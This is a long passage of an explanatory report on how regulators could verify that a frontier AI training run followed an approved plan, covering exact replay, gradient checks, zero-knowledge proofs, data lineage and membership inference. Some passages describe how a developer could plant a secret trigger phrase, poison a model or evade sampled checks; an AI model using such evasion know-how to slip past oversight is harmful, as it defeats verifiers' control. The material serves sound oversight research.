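Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

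A chip divides the additions in a training step among thousands of threads that run in parallel. How it divides them depends on its number of cores, its amount of fast memory, and the kernels it runs, which are the small programs that carry out each operation.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeat runs on one type of chip gave identical results, but the model's accuracy across the three types was 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

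A verifier should use the same type of chip as the developer, but this may not be enough. If 1,024 chips repeat the work of 16,384, each handles a different share of the data than in the original run, and the chips may combine their gradients in a different order. To get an exact match, the smaller cluster would have to add the gradients in the same order as the larger one.

Exact repeats are possible at large scale when one company controls all the machines. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) describes a fully deterministic system for training the company's largest model at the time. Engineers used it to repeat calculations and find chips that caused silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. They expected this to affect training every week or two.

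These errors could also make an honest developer fail a check. At the same rate, three to six of them would occur during the example plan's 43 days of pretraining. If the developer missed them all, a verifier checking 300 of 1,000 segments would have at least a 66% chance of picking an affected one. With 300 of 10,000 segments, the chance would be 9–17%. The second check that follows a failure should therefore include a search for faulty hardware.

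### Making the repeat exact

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh remove the differences between chips' results by using extra precision and a log. To train a model that uses 32-bit numbers, the trainer does the arithmetic with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits. Different chips usually disagree only in the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding makes their answers identical.

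Rounding fails when the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2 but 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

Since the weights then match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes. Each side builds a Merkle tree from its checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare the branches below and follow the first one that differs, repeating this until they reach the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten rounds. In the original scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run, but the same kind of log should also work for single segments.

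The method produced identical weights on every pair of the three chip types. Srivastava and colleagues used it to train an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and to fine-tune the 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor.

For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only 20–25 of the logged choices in a typical step. A dishonest trainer could pick rounding choices that favour a particular result, but so few of them matter that the trainer would have little control over the model.

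The log's size would be a serious obstacle for the example plan. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the log needed about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for 20 trillion tokens would take up nearly 800 petabytes, about 28 times as much as 10,000 checkpoints. A model with 200 billion weights would need far more per token. Higher-precision arithmetic would also lose much of the speed that frontier developers gain by training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

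*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the log by fixing the order of operations. In matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, its software library, RepOps, still calculates different entries of the result in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order.

This makes less use of the chip's parallel hardware. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer than usual on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a much smaller chip. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. These tests used 32-bit numbers, and the library did not yet support training split across several chips.

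Verde uses exact repeats in a procedure called refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverge. The referee then compares hashes within that step to find the first operation with different results, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. If at least one company is honest, the referee will accept the correct result.

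Paying a second company to repeat a whole frontier run would double its cost, but the dispute procedure could still be useful after a failed check. Split into 10,000 segments, the example run has 2 billion tokens per segment, or 250 steps at Olmo 3's 8 million tokens per step. If the developer and the verifier could both repeat their calculations exactly, they could find the disputed step by comparing about 16 hashes, and then 16 more. An independent expert could recompute one operation for a regulator or court without a large cluster.

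Exact replay has since worked on larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that all 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested, on models with 7–14 billion weights, repeated exactly. For the models with 7 and 8 billion weights, accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary 16-bit training.

### Allowing for small differences

If exact repeats are impractical, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. A loose limit can let false records through. For their image classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues had to allow differences of 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One run passed even though the trainer had not computed the last 15 of the 50 steps in a checked segment.

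Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. In their method, OVIG, the verifier re-runs an interval of training and then calculates two gradients on the same batch of data, one from its own final weights and one from the developer's. It sorts the differences between the gradients by size and checks them at many points, from smallest to largest, against limits measured on honest runs. It checks many points because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights.

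OVIG was tested against four kinds of deviation on language, image-classification and image-generation models. The trainer left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, secretly calculated with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, or altered the input data. OVIG caught every altered interval and raised no false alarms in these tests. Detecting a secret switch to lower precision is especially useful for the example plan, because FLOP estimates can miss it.

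Su and colleagues also simulated a trainer that knew the limits and tried to change particular predictions as much as possible without exceeding them. They compared OVIG with a check based on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning. When the verifier repeated 2,000 steps at a time, the trainer could change all of the chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, without failing the distance check, but it changed none of them under OVIG's limits.

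Checking 5% of a run this way would add 14.3% to the total computation, mostly because five verifiers each repeat the same intervals. Storing evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the storage needed from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. These are calculated figures for a million-step run that adjusts only 24.9 million weights.

That run also uses a simple optimizer with no internal state. Large language models usually need a more complex one, such as Adam, whose state takes up twice as much space as the weights. Su and colleagues do not cover attacks that target this state directly, so anyone verifying a frontier run would need a separate way to check the optimizer state.

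For the example plan, the most practical approach is probably to use the same type of chip and the developer's own deterministic settings, and set numerical limits for any remaining differences. The reviewer should require a trial replay before approving the plan, since it may be impossible to add deterministic settings or missing records after training.

### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay shows that the declared data, code and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. This is strong evidence for that segment, but changes in segments that weren't replayed can go undetected. Suppose the developer altered 2 billion tokens of training to make the model respond to a secret phrase. Checking 300 of 1,000 segments would have only a 30% chance of finding this, as calculated earlier, and checking 300 of 10,000 only a 3% chance. Shorter segments save computation when deviations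 are widespread, but not when a deviation fits inside one segment.

Replay also cannot rule out other training, since it tests only the declared run. However, if the developer secretly fine-tuned the approved model and put the altered weights back into the main run, the hashes would no longer link up, unless the developer disguised the fine-tuning as part of an ordinary segment.

The verifier can repeat declared fine-tuning in full rather than rely on a sample, because a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take about seven hours on its 1,024 chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training data.

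A match also does not show that the data was harmless. If the lodged dataset contains virology papers, re-running the training on them will produce a match as reliably as with any other data, so the verifier has to inspect the data separately.

A determined developer might also try to construct a false transcript that leads to the real weights. Proof-of-learning assumes that a cheat wants to avoid the cost of training, but Shavit points out that a company hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend more on the false transcript than it spent on the run.

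An approved plan makes such a forgery harder, because the developer must submit the seed, settings and data order before it knows what weights they will produce. This protection is weaker if the developer can change the data order during the run, so the reviewer should receive a new hash with each amendment, before the affected training starts.

### Whose machines, and who sees the weights

The verifier needs enough chips to hold the model. The example model's weights and optimizer state would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and training needs more memory for intermediate results.

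If the verifier used the developer's cluster, the chips would be identical and the weights would stay in the building. But the developer controls those machines and could rig them to give the expected answer. Using an outside auditor's cluster avoids this problem but requires sending out weights that thieves or competitors would want.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that rival training services could audit each other. When a model's weights are secret, however, their scheme works only if the developer trusts the auditor to see them. Frontier developers are unlikely to trust a direct competitor with their weights. OVIG does not protect data privacy during an audit.

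The small trusted cluster that Shavit proposes would suit domestic oversight better, since only the results of the checks leave it. Shavit warns that keeping the cluster compatible with developers' systems may be difficult. He also expects companies to accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase. In the example plan, repeating 3% of pretraining would be near the lower figure, excluding storage and staff costs.

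The developer could also do most of the repeating itself, while the trusted cluster confirms small parts of the work. This would work well with a system like Liu and Sharma's, which records a fingerprint of the weights at every step. The verifier would choose steps at random after training, and the developer would regenerate the weights for each one from the last checkpoint stored before it. A step of 8 million tokens takes about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so 64 H100s could repeat it in just over six minutes.

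Those 64 chips would fit in eight servers, which the verifier could keep in a locked room at the developer's site. The regenerated weights would match the fingerprints only if the developer repeated its training exactly, as Google's deterministic system was designed to do.

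## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the developer to load its weights and data onto a machine that somebody else trusts. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the developer convince a verifier that it did a computation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it.

Suppose one training step changes a single weight from 3 to 7 by adding 4. The developer wants to prove that the new weight is the old weight plus the update, without revealing any of the three numbers.

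1. For each secret number, the developer raises 2 to that power, divides by 11 and publishes the remainder. 2<sup>3</sup> is 8, which leaves 8. 2<sup>4</sup> is 16, which leaves 5. 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, which leaves 7.
2. The verifier multiplies the first two published numbers and divides by 11. 8 × 5 is 40, which leaves 7, the same as the third published number.

The check works because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. If the developer had changed the weight to 8 instead, it would have published 3, and the check would have failed. Anyone could work out secrets this small by trial and error. Real systems use enormous numbers, which should make working backward impractical. They also mix in random numbers so that nobody can test a guess.

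Training also involves multiplication and more complicated functions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual tools. For matrix multiplication, the verifier sends a series of random challenges that a false result would almost certainly fail. For other functions, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. The verifier can usually check the finished proof in seconds or less.

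Such proofs appeal to developers because, as *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out, protecting intellectual property often rules out letting a verifier inspect the weights and data. Unlike attestation, the proofs also don't require trusting a chip manufacturer. But several of the systems below build their commitments from elliptic curves, and Valsorda's warning may extend to these.

### What people have proved so far

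Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Later systems handled small neural networks that classify images. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves each training step in full, including backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight. ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, also proves individual steps. Sun and colleagues made proofs for million-weight networks practical by combining the proofs of different layers and steps without following the order in which training computed them.

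*VeriLoRA* (2025) extends this to language models, but only for fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation. The times below come from Xia and colleagues and from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | About 1,000 | 10 minutes for the training, after an hour of preparing commitments |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
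| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes per fine-tuning step |

At the top of that range, *VeriLoRA* needs about 250 seconds to prove one training step of a model with 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. If the same ratio held for pretraining in the example plan, proving every step would occupy all 16,384 chips for about 118 years.

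The true figure would probably be worse. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can commit to them once, which takes 3–9 minutes, and reuse that commitment at every step. Pretraining changes every weight at every step, so the developer could not reuse the commitment.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that this proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long its training took. Such a proof could confirm a claimed test score, but it could not show that the training followed the approved plan, because two models with the same score may have been trained very differently.

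### Why proofs are slow and chips' rounding is a problem

Proof systems do exact arithmetic on whole numbers, but AI chips round their results. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a calculation slightly different from the one the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for checking a model's answers but not for checking its training, where the verifier wants to know what the chips computed.

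Rounding also rules out a shortcut. Suppose the developer says that matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less work, and a wrong C almost always fails. But if C came from a chip that rounds, its values depend on the order in which numbers were added. The two sides add numbers in different orders, so even a correct C can fail.

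The other obstacle is the amount of computation. According to Xia and colleagues, some proof systems use 256-bit numbers, so one multiplication takes many chip operations, and most provers leave the fastest parts of an AI chip idle. The prover must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

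The compute needed to prove inference is falling quickly. Ansari wrote in September 2026 that proofs of inference still needed research and development before anyone could use them at frontier scale. But Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens per second from a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. It uses 8-bit whole numbers, which avoid the rounding problem. This progress doesn't carry over directly to training, because no frontier developer does all of its pretraining in 8-bit whole numbers.

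### A proposal for frontier pretraining

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to get around both obstacles. Their design proves the chips' real arithmetic, rounding included, but only for random samples of the training:

1. Before training, the developer lodges a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random documents from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves the result. This shows that the committed specification describes code that really runs.
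2. At every step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain.
3. Network taps hash the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent consistent hashes for training that never happened.
4. The auditor signs the chain as final and then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed selects the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
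5. The developer repeats the selected work on its own chips and feeds the results into a public proof program. The program compares them with the hashes and recalculates the selected numbers. The auditor receives only the proof, which is about 200 kilobytes.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has one layer on each of two servers. The first server multiplies the data by its weights, replaces any negative results with zero and sends the output to the second. If the auditor selects one number in that output, the proof has to show that the data and weights used to compute it match the committed hashes and produce this number. It also has to show that the number appears in the right place in the message the tap recorded.

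To handle rounding, the proof program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and applies the chip's rounding rules to them. Doing this for every number is too slow. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B can produce 34 million numbers, so the program checks 4,605 of them. The chance of missing every wrong number is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> if 1% of the numbers are wrong, but 63% if only 1 in 10,000 is wrong.

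The design is strongest at enforcing a limit on computation. Each step's proof can add to a running total of FLOP and fail if the total exceeds the limit. A model wider than the developer declared would fail the first check of its weights, and the taps would reveal extra steps. Extra data is also easy to detect, because any step that used it would have inputs that aren't in the committed dataset. If the developer in the example plan mixed an extra trillion tokens into the recorded run, 95 random checks of the inputs would catch it 99% of the time, while comparing FLOP totals might miss it.

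The developer can keep the architecture secret from the auditor, who sees only the specification's hash. This secrecy matters less when checking a run against an approved plan, because the reviewer already knows the model's main features. The reviewer could approve the full specification and give the auditor its hash.

### What the estimates rest on

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

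| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Target for improved software; an early version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% | Calculated |
| **Total slowdown and storage** | **About 2–10%** | |
| Proving an illustrative set of samples | 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
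| Time to a working proof of concept | About 36 months | Judgement |

Apart from the repeatability tests and the early hashing software, these are targets for a system that nobody has built. A proof of concept would be ready in mid-2029 if the timetable holds.

Even the measured figure may be too low for a frontier run. The overhead of repeatability was 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with passages of 8,192, the length Meta used for most of Llama 3.1's pretraining. Frontier developers also usually split individual layers across chips, which the test didn't do. The settings that make this splitting repeatable cut the speed of communication between those chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think new software could remove most of the loss and that the chips could do other work while they wait.

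The 81 terabytes also cover only 100 steps, which take less than two minutes at about one second per step, the speed the proposal treats as typical. Keeping the weights from all 2.5 million steps of the example plan, at 8 million tokens per step, would take about an exabyte (a million terabytes). A verifier who arrives months later would therefore depend on the developer repeating the selected steps exactly from ordinary checkpoints. If the developer can't produce the data for a selected step, the verifier has to count that as a failure instead of picking another step.

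### What the proposal leaves out

The proposal covers only the pretraining of dense models in one data centre. It does not yet cover:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The developer would also have to commit to the model's choice of experts for each token and prove it. DeepSeek-V3 would be outside the scheme.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The developer would have to prove that the rollouts came from the model and that the scoring followed the plan. In the example plan, reinforcement learning is a sixth of the computation.
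- **Training across several data centres.** Different companies may control the links between sites, and the records from each site have to agree.
- **Traffic inside a server.** The taps see only what passes between servers, so they could miss a small model that a developer trained on the eight chips of one server.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation in the chips' own number formats. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, and their first goal is to do it for a model with only a million weights. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the scheme.

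Faulty chips could also make honest runs fail verification much more often than Google's experience with Gemini suggests. At the error rates cited in the proposal, the example plan's pretraining would have about 170–1,700 silent errors, compared with three to six at Google's rate. A verifier would need error rates measured on the actual cluster before deciding how to treat a failed check.

### Why 10% and 500,000-fold can both be right

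Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000-fold. At that overhead, 43 days of pretraining on the example cluster would take nearly 59,000 years. This estimate does not conflict with an overhead of 2–10%, because the two figures are for different tasks.

The 500,000-fold figure is for proving the training with existing methods. The 2–10% figure is how much training costs rise when the developer keeps the records needed for later proofs. It doesn't include the proofs themselves, which the developer would produce for only a tiny part of the run.

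The proofs would still require a lot of computation. By the proposal's estimates, fully checking one step would take about 25 minutes on 16,384 chips, roughly 1,500 times as long as the step, even though the program checks only a sample of its numbers. The example set of samples uses just 0.33% of the budget because it includes only ten full steps. The rest are much narrower checks, such as a single matrix multiplication.

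Proving more steps gives stronger assurance but costs more. If the developer altered 1% of all steps, a sample of 1,000 would miss every altered step only about once in 23,000 attempts. But at about $14,000 per full step, proving 1,000 steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the budget. That sample would still have only a 10% chance of catching a change to about 250 steps, or 2 billion tokens, of the example plan's pretraining.

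Replaying the same 1,000 steps would take about 0.04% as much computation as pretraining. A domestic regulator that can keep a few trusted servers at the developer's site could therefore check those steps with far less computation by replaying them than by using zero-knowledge proofs. The extra computation for the proofs would be justified mainly if the two sides could not agree on any machine to trust with the weights.

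## Checking the training data

Replay can confirm that the developer trained on the lodged files, but not where those files came from or what they contain. To check both, the verifier needs data lineage records, which trace each document from its source to the training step that used it. The table shows this trace for one web page.

| Step | What happens to the page | Record the step should leave |
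|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler downloads it | Web address, date, hash of the raw page |
| Filtering | Software extracts the text and scores it for quality and banned topics | Version of the filter, score, decision to keep or remove |
| Deduplication | Software finds copies and keeps one | Identifiers of the removed copies and the surviving one |
| Mixing | The developer sets how much of each source to use | Share of each source, number of times the page repeats |
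| Tokenising | Software splits the text into tokens | Hash of the tokenizer, position in the token files |
| Ordering | A random generator assigns the page to a training step | Seed, step number, place in the batch |

If every step uses the same identifier for a page, the verifier can trace the page in both directions. The verifier can pick random passages from the training batches and trace them back to their sources. A passage without a source is a deviation. It can also pick documents that the filter removed and check that they don't reappear later. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the example plan uses 20 billion documents. Keeping 200 bytes of records on each would take 4 terabytes, not much more than a single checkpoint.

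Some projects already publish totals. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a set of medical language models, lists how many rows of data remained after each filtering step. Such totals should add up, but they still would if the developer had swapped one document for another, so the verifier also needs the hashes.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, most integrity tools for machine learning check the data rather than the training, and none leave a record that an outsider can audit. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that lists the documents in each batch with a commitment to the resulting weights. An auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the ledger, but would still have to replay some steps to know that the training happened as recorded.

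### Testing claims about use and proportions

To test a claim that the developer used a particular document, the verifier looks up the document in the log of the data order, checks its Merkle proof and replays the step that used it. To test a claim about a whole dataset, the verifier does this for a random sample of its documents.

The verifier can check the proportions of each type of data by counting tokens in the same log, provided the plan defines the categories. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives Meta's mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. A Python tutorial could count as code or as general knowledge, and two classifiers may label it differently, so the plan should include the classifier itself. The verifier can then run it on a random sample. With 10,000 passages of equal length, the estimate of a 17% share would be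 within about 0.75 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time.

Outsiders can also roughly estimate the mix of training data without any records. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes prompting a model with a random token and using a classifier to guess which source the resulting text resembles. For a public mix of seven sources, most of the estimated shares were close to the true ones. But *LLMSurgeon* (2026) points out that a model may not produce each type of text in the same proportion as in its training data.

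The tokenizer also gives evidence about the training data, because developers build it from a sample of text that usually resembles the pretraining data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows how to work out the makeup of that sample from the tokenizer's list of merged word pieces. If the developer reused an old tokenizer, this method gives no information about the new data.

### Proof of training data

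Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test cheap enough for a verifier to apply to the whole run. They call the general problem proof of training data. A developer trains on one dataset and may claim to have used another. A valid proof system has to meet two conditions:

- The verifier accepts an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ<sub>1</sub>.
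- The verifier rejects a record that names the wrong dataset with probability at least 1 − δ<sub>2</sub>, whatever false record the developer could feasibly compute.

Both δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> should be small. The second condition is stricter than the one in proof-of-learning, which covers only cheats that save computation. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests but don't claim to have met this standard. The most important test relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on.

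They measure this as

memorisation = average loss on text held out of training − loss on the document.

A positive number means that the model predicts the document better than text it has never seen. For a document used between two checkpoints, memorisation typically jumps at the second checkpoint and then gradually fades. The verifier can therefore test each segment without repeating it:

1. It picks 1% of the documents that the developer says it used in the segment.
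2. It measures how much memorisation of each one changed between the checkpoints before and after the segment.
3. It does the same for held-out documents and notes the range of the lowest tenth of their results.
4. It counts how many of the supposedly used documents fall in that range.

Any documents the developer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall in the lowest range. If 2% of all the sampled documents fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment, since 2% is a fifth of 10%.

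Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. The test could distinguish a complete segment from one with 5% of its data missing. It also worked on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a public family with a published data order, but gave only a loose limit for one with 70 million. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training.

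The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the training. At that rate, testing the example plan's pretraining would take about nine days on the verifier's 1,024 chips. Omitting 5% of the data from one of the pretraining's 1,000 segments would leave out a billion tokens, so smaller omissions could still matter.

The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra documents to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% more from GitHub, the memorisation results looked normal. But the weights had changed unusually far, and replaying the segment confirmed the addition. A developer could avoid the unusually large weight change by removing as much declared text as it added, although the memorisation test might then detect the omission. Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss a modest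 addition to a few segments.

They also make it harder to invent a false dataset after training. The developer has to calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the documents, and the seed determines the starting weights and the data order. Changing a document would therefore change the order, which would no longer match the checkpoints. If new data arrives during the run, the developer calculates a new seed for it, so this approach would suit a plan with amendments.

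In later work, Su and colleagues also tried their simulated attack on Qwen3-4B against a memorisation test. The trainer changed 86% of the chosen predictions and still passed the test, the same share as with no test. Liu and Sharma found that their system, which replays a random 1% of training steps, reliably caught added data that the memorisation test missed. It also records a fingerprint of every short run of tokens in each batch, so a verifier can check whether an exact passage appears anywhere in the recorded training.

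*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests where a model came from by using the fact that memorisation of training passages fades as training continues. If a model predicts later training passages better than earlier ones, it probably descends from a run that used the passages in that order. The signal was much stronger in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights than in those with 1.4 billion or fewer.

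### Guessing from the finished model

Without checkpoints or a data log, a verifier can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version treats an unusually low loss on the text as a sign that the model was trained on it. But the loss can also be low because the text is made up of common phrases, even if the model was never trained on that text.

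Stronger versions correct for this by training comparison models, some with the text and some without it. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models to test how well this works. They report AUC, the chance that the method rates a training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a text that wasn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

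Methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data scored between 0.547 and 0.699 when they used 128 comparison models and were tested on models that had seen each text once. The score on the largest model, which had about 1 billion weights, was 0.553. Simpler methods often do no better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared text from before and after the model's cutoff date, so the methods may only have detected that the newer text was different.

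The scores are probably low partly because training once on one text among millions changes a model very little. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Membership inference also works much better on fine-tuned models, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). For pretraining in the example plan, training even one full-sized comparison model would take as much compute as the original run.

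Testing a whole dataset is easier because weak signals add up. Suppose a method with a score of 0.55 compares 1,000 independent pairs of texts, each with one from the suspect dataset and one the model has definitely not seen. If the developer used the dataset, the method should pick the suspect text about 550 times. Random guessing would reach 550 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tests.

This approach, called dataset inference, has its own problem. If the unseen texts differ in style or date, the method can find a difference even if the model saw neither group. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

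- *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes generating artificial texts to use as the unseen group, then correcting for the differences between real and artificial text.
- Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, train two groups of comparison models, one with the dataset and one without, and see which group's written answers are closer to the suspect model's.
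- *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how much its output shifts. The shift is larger for data it has seen before.
- *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to avoid both comparison models and unseen texts.

These methods are mainly for copyright owners who have no help from the developer. An approved plan can make the task easier by requiring the developer to set aside a random share of each source before training, which gives the verifier unseen text from the same source. This helps confirm that the developer used a dataset, but it is less helpful for confirming that the developer didn't, because a weak signal may mean that the test missed the data.

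### A filtered model seen from outside

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing biology text from the training data has a visible effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strictest filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in the later midtraining phase.

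A milder filter sent the midtraining documents with blocked terms to a classifier, which approved nearly half of them. This filter keeps more useful text than the strict rule, which removes all such documents, including a lot of harmless biology. But a verifier can check the strict rule with a plain text search, while checking the milder one requires the exact classifier.

In tests, filtered models did about as well as guessing when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge did not suffer. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were less reliable, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtered models could also use a biology passage included in the question, so a verifier would have to turn off web search before testing.

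A low score still does not prove that the developer filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues got similar scores from unfiltered models by using circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics. They could distinguish the two kinds of model by training them further. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the biology knowledge they lacked. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text.

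A verifier with access to the weights could repeat this experiment but would have trouble interpreting the result, because O'Brien and colleagues had an unfiltered twin for comparison and nobody will train one for a frontier model. The same problem affects Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

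Other training methods can also change how quickly a model relearns a topic. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At 1 billion weights, this model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. Under the example plan, this technique could count as a breach because it uses excluded text to suppress what the model knows. A reviewer who wanted to allow it would have to write an exception.

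### Why absence is harder to prove

The verifier can prove that the developer used a document by finding it once in the training data, but proving that the developer did not use it requires searching all of the data and ruling out any training outside the record.

The verifier has enough compute to search the lodged data. The example plan allows its classifier to flag at most 1 in 100,000 documents. If the verifier checked 300,000 random documents and none were flagged, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. It could also check every document. A classifier with 400 million weights would need about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to read 20 trillion tokens, which would take about 11 hours on the verifier's chips. A full search is better for finding rare documents. These matter even for large models, since Liu and Sharma cite research showing that the number of malicious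 samples needed to poison a model barely grows with its size.

This check is only as reliable as the search it uses. *Hubble* (2025) describes an index that quickly finds exact matches across a whole training set. But an exact search for "heat the sample to 60 degrees for ten minutes" would miss "keep it at 60 °C for 600 seconds". *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that large web datasets can also contain translations of the same text. A list of English search terms would miss many of those.

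Developers have the same problem when they try to keep test questions out of training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reviewed the methods named in major model releases and found that all compare wording, usually by looking for shared strings of 10 to 20 words or tokens. One release, Gemini 2.5, mentioned checking meaning but did not explain how. Classifiers and searches by meaning can catch more paraphrases, but they raise more false alarms.

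Synthetic text is even harder to check, because a model trained on the excluded papers can paraphrase them without naming a source. A developer could remove every virology paper and still train on a summary of each one. The lineage record for synthetic text should therefore include the model that generated it, the prompts and, where possible, that model's training data.

### The EU's public summary

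The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, but in much less detail than an audit needs.

| Subject | EU summary | What the verifier needs |
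|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Exact count |
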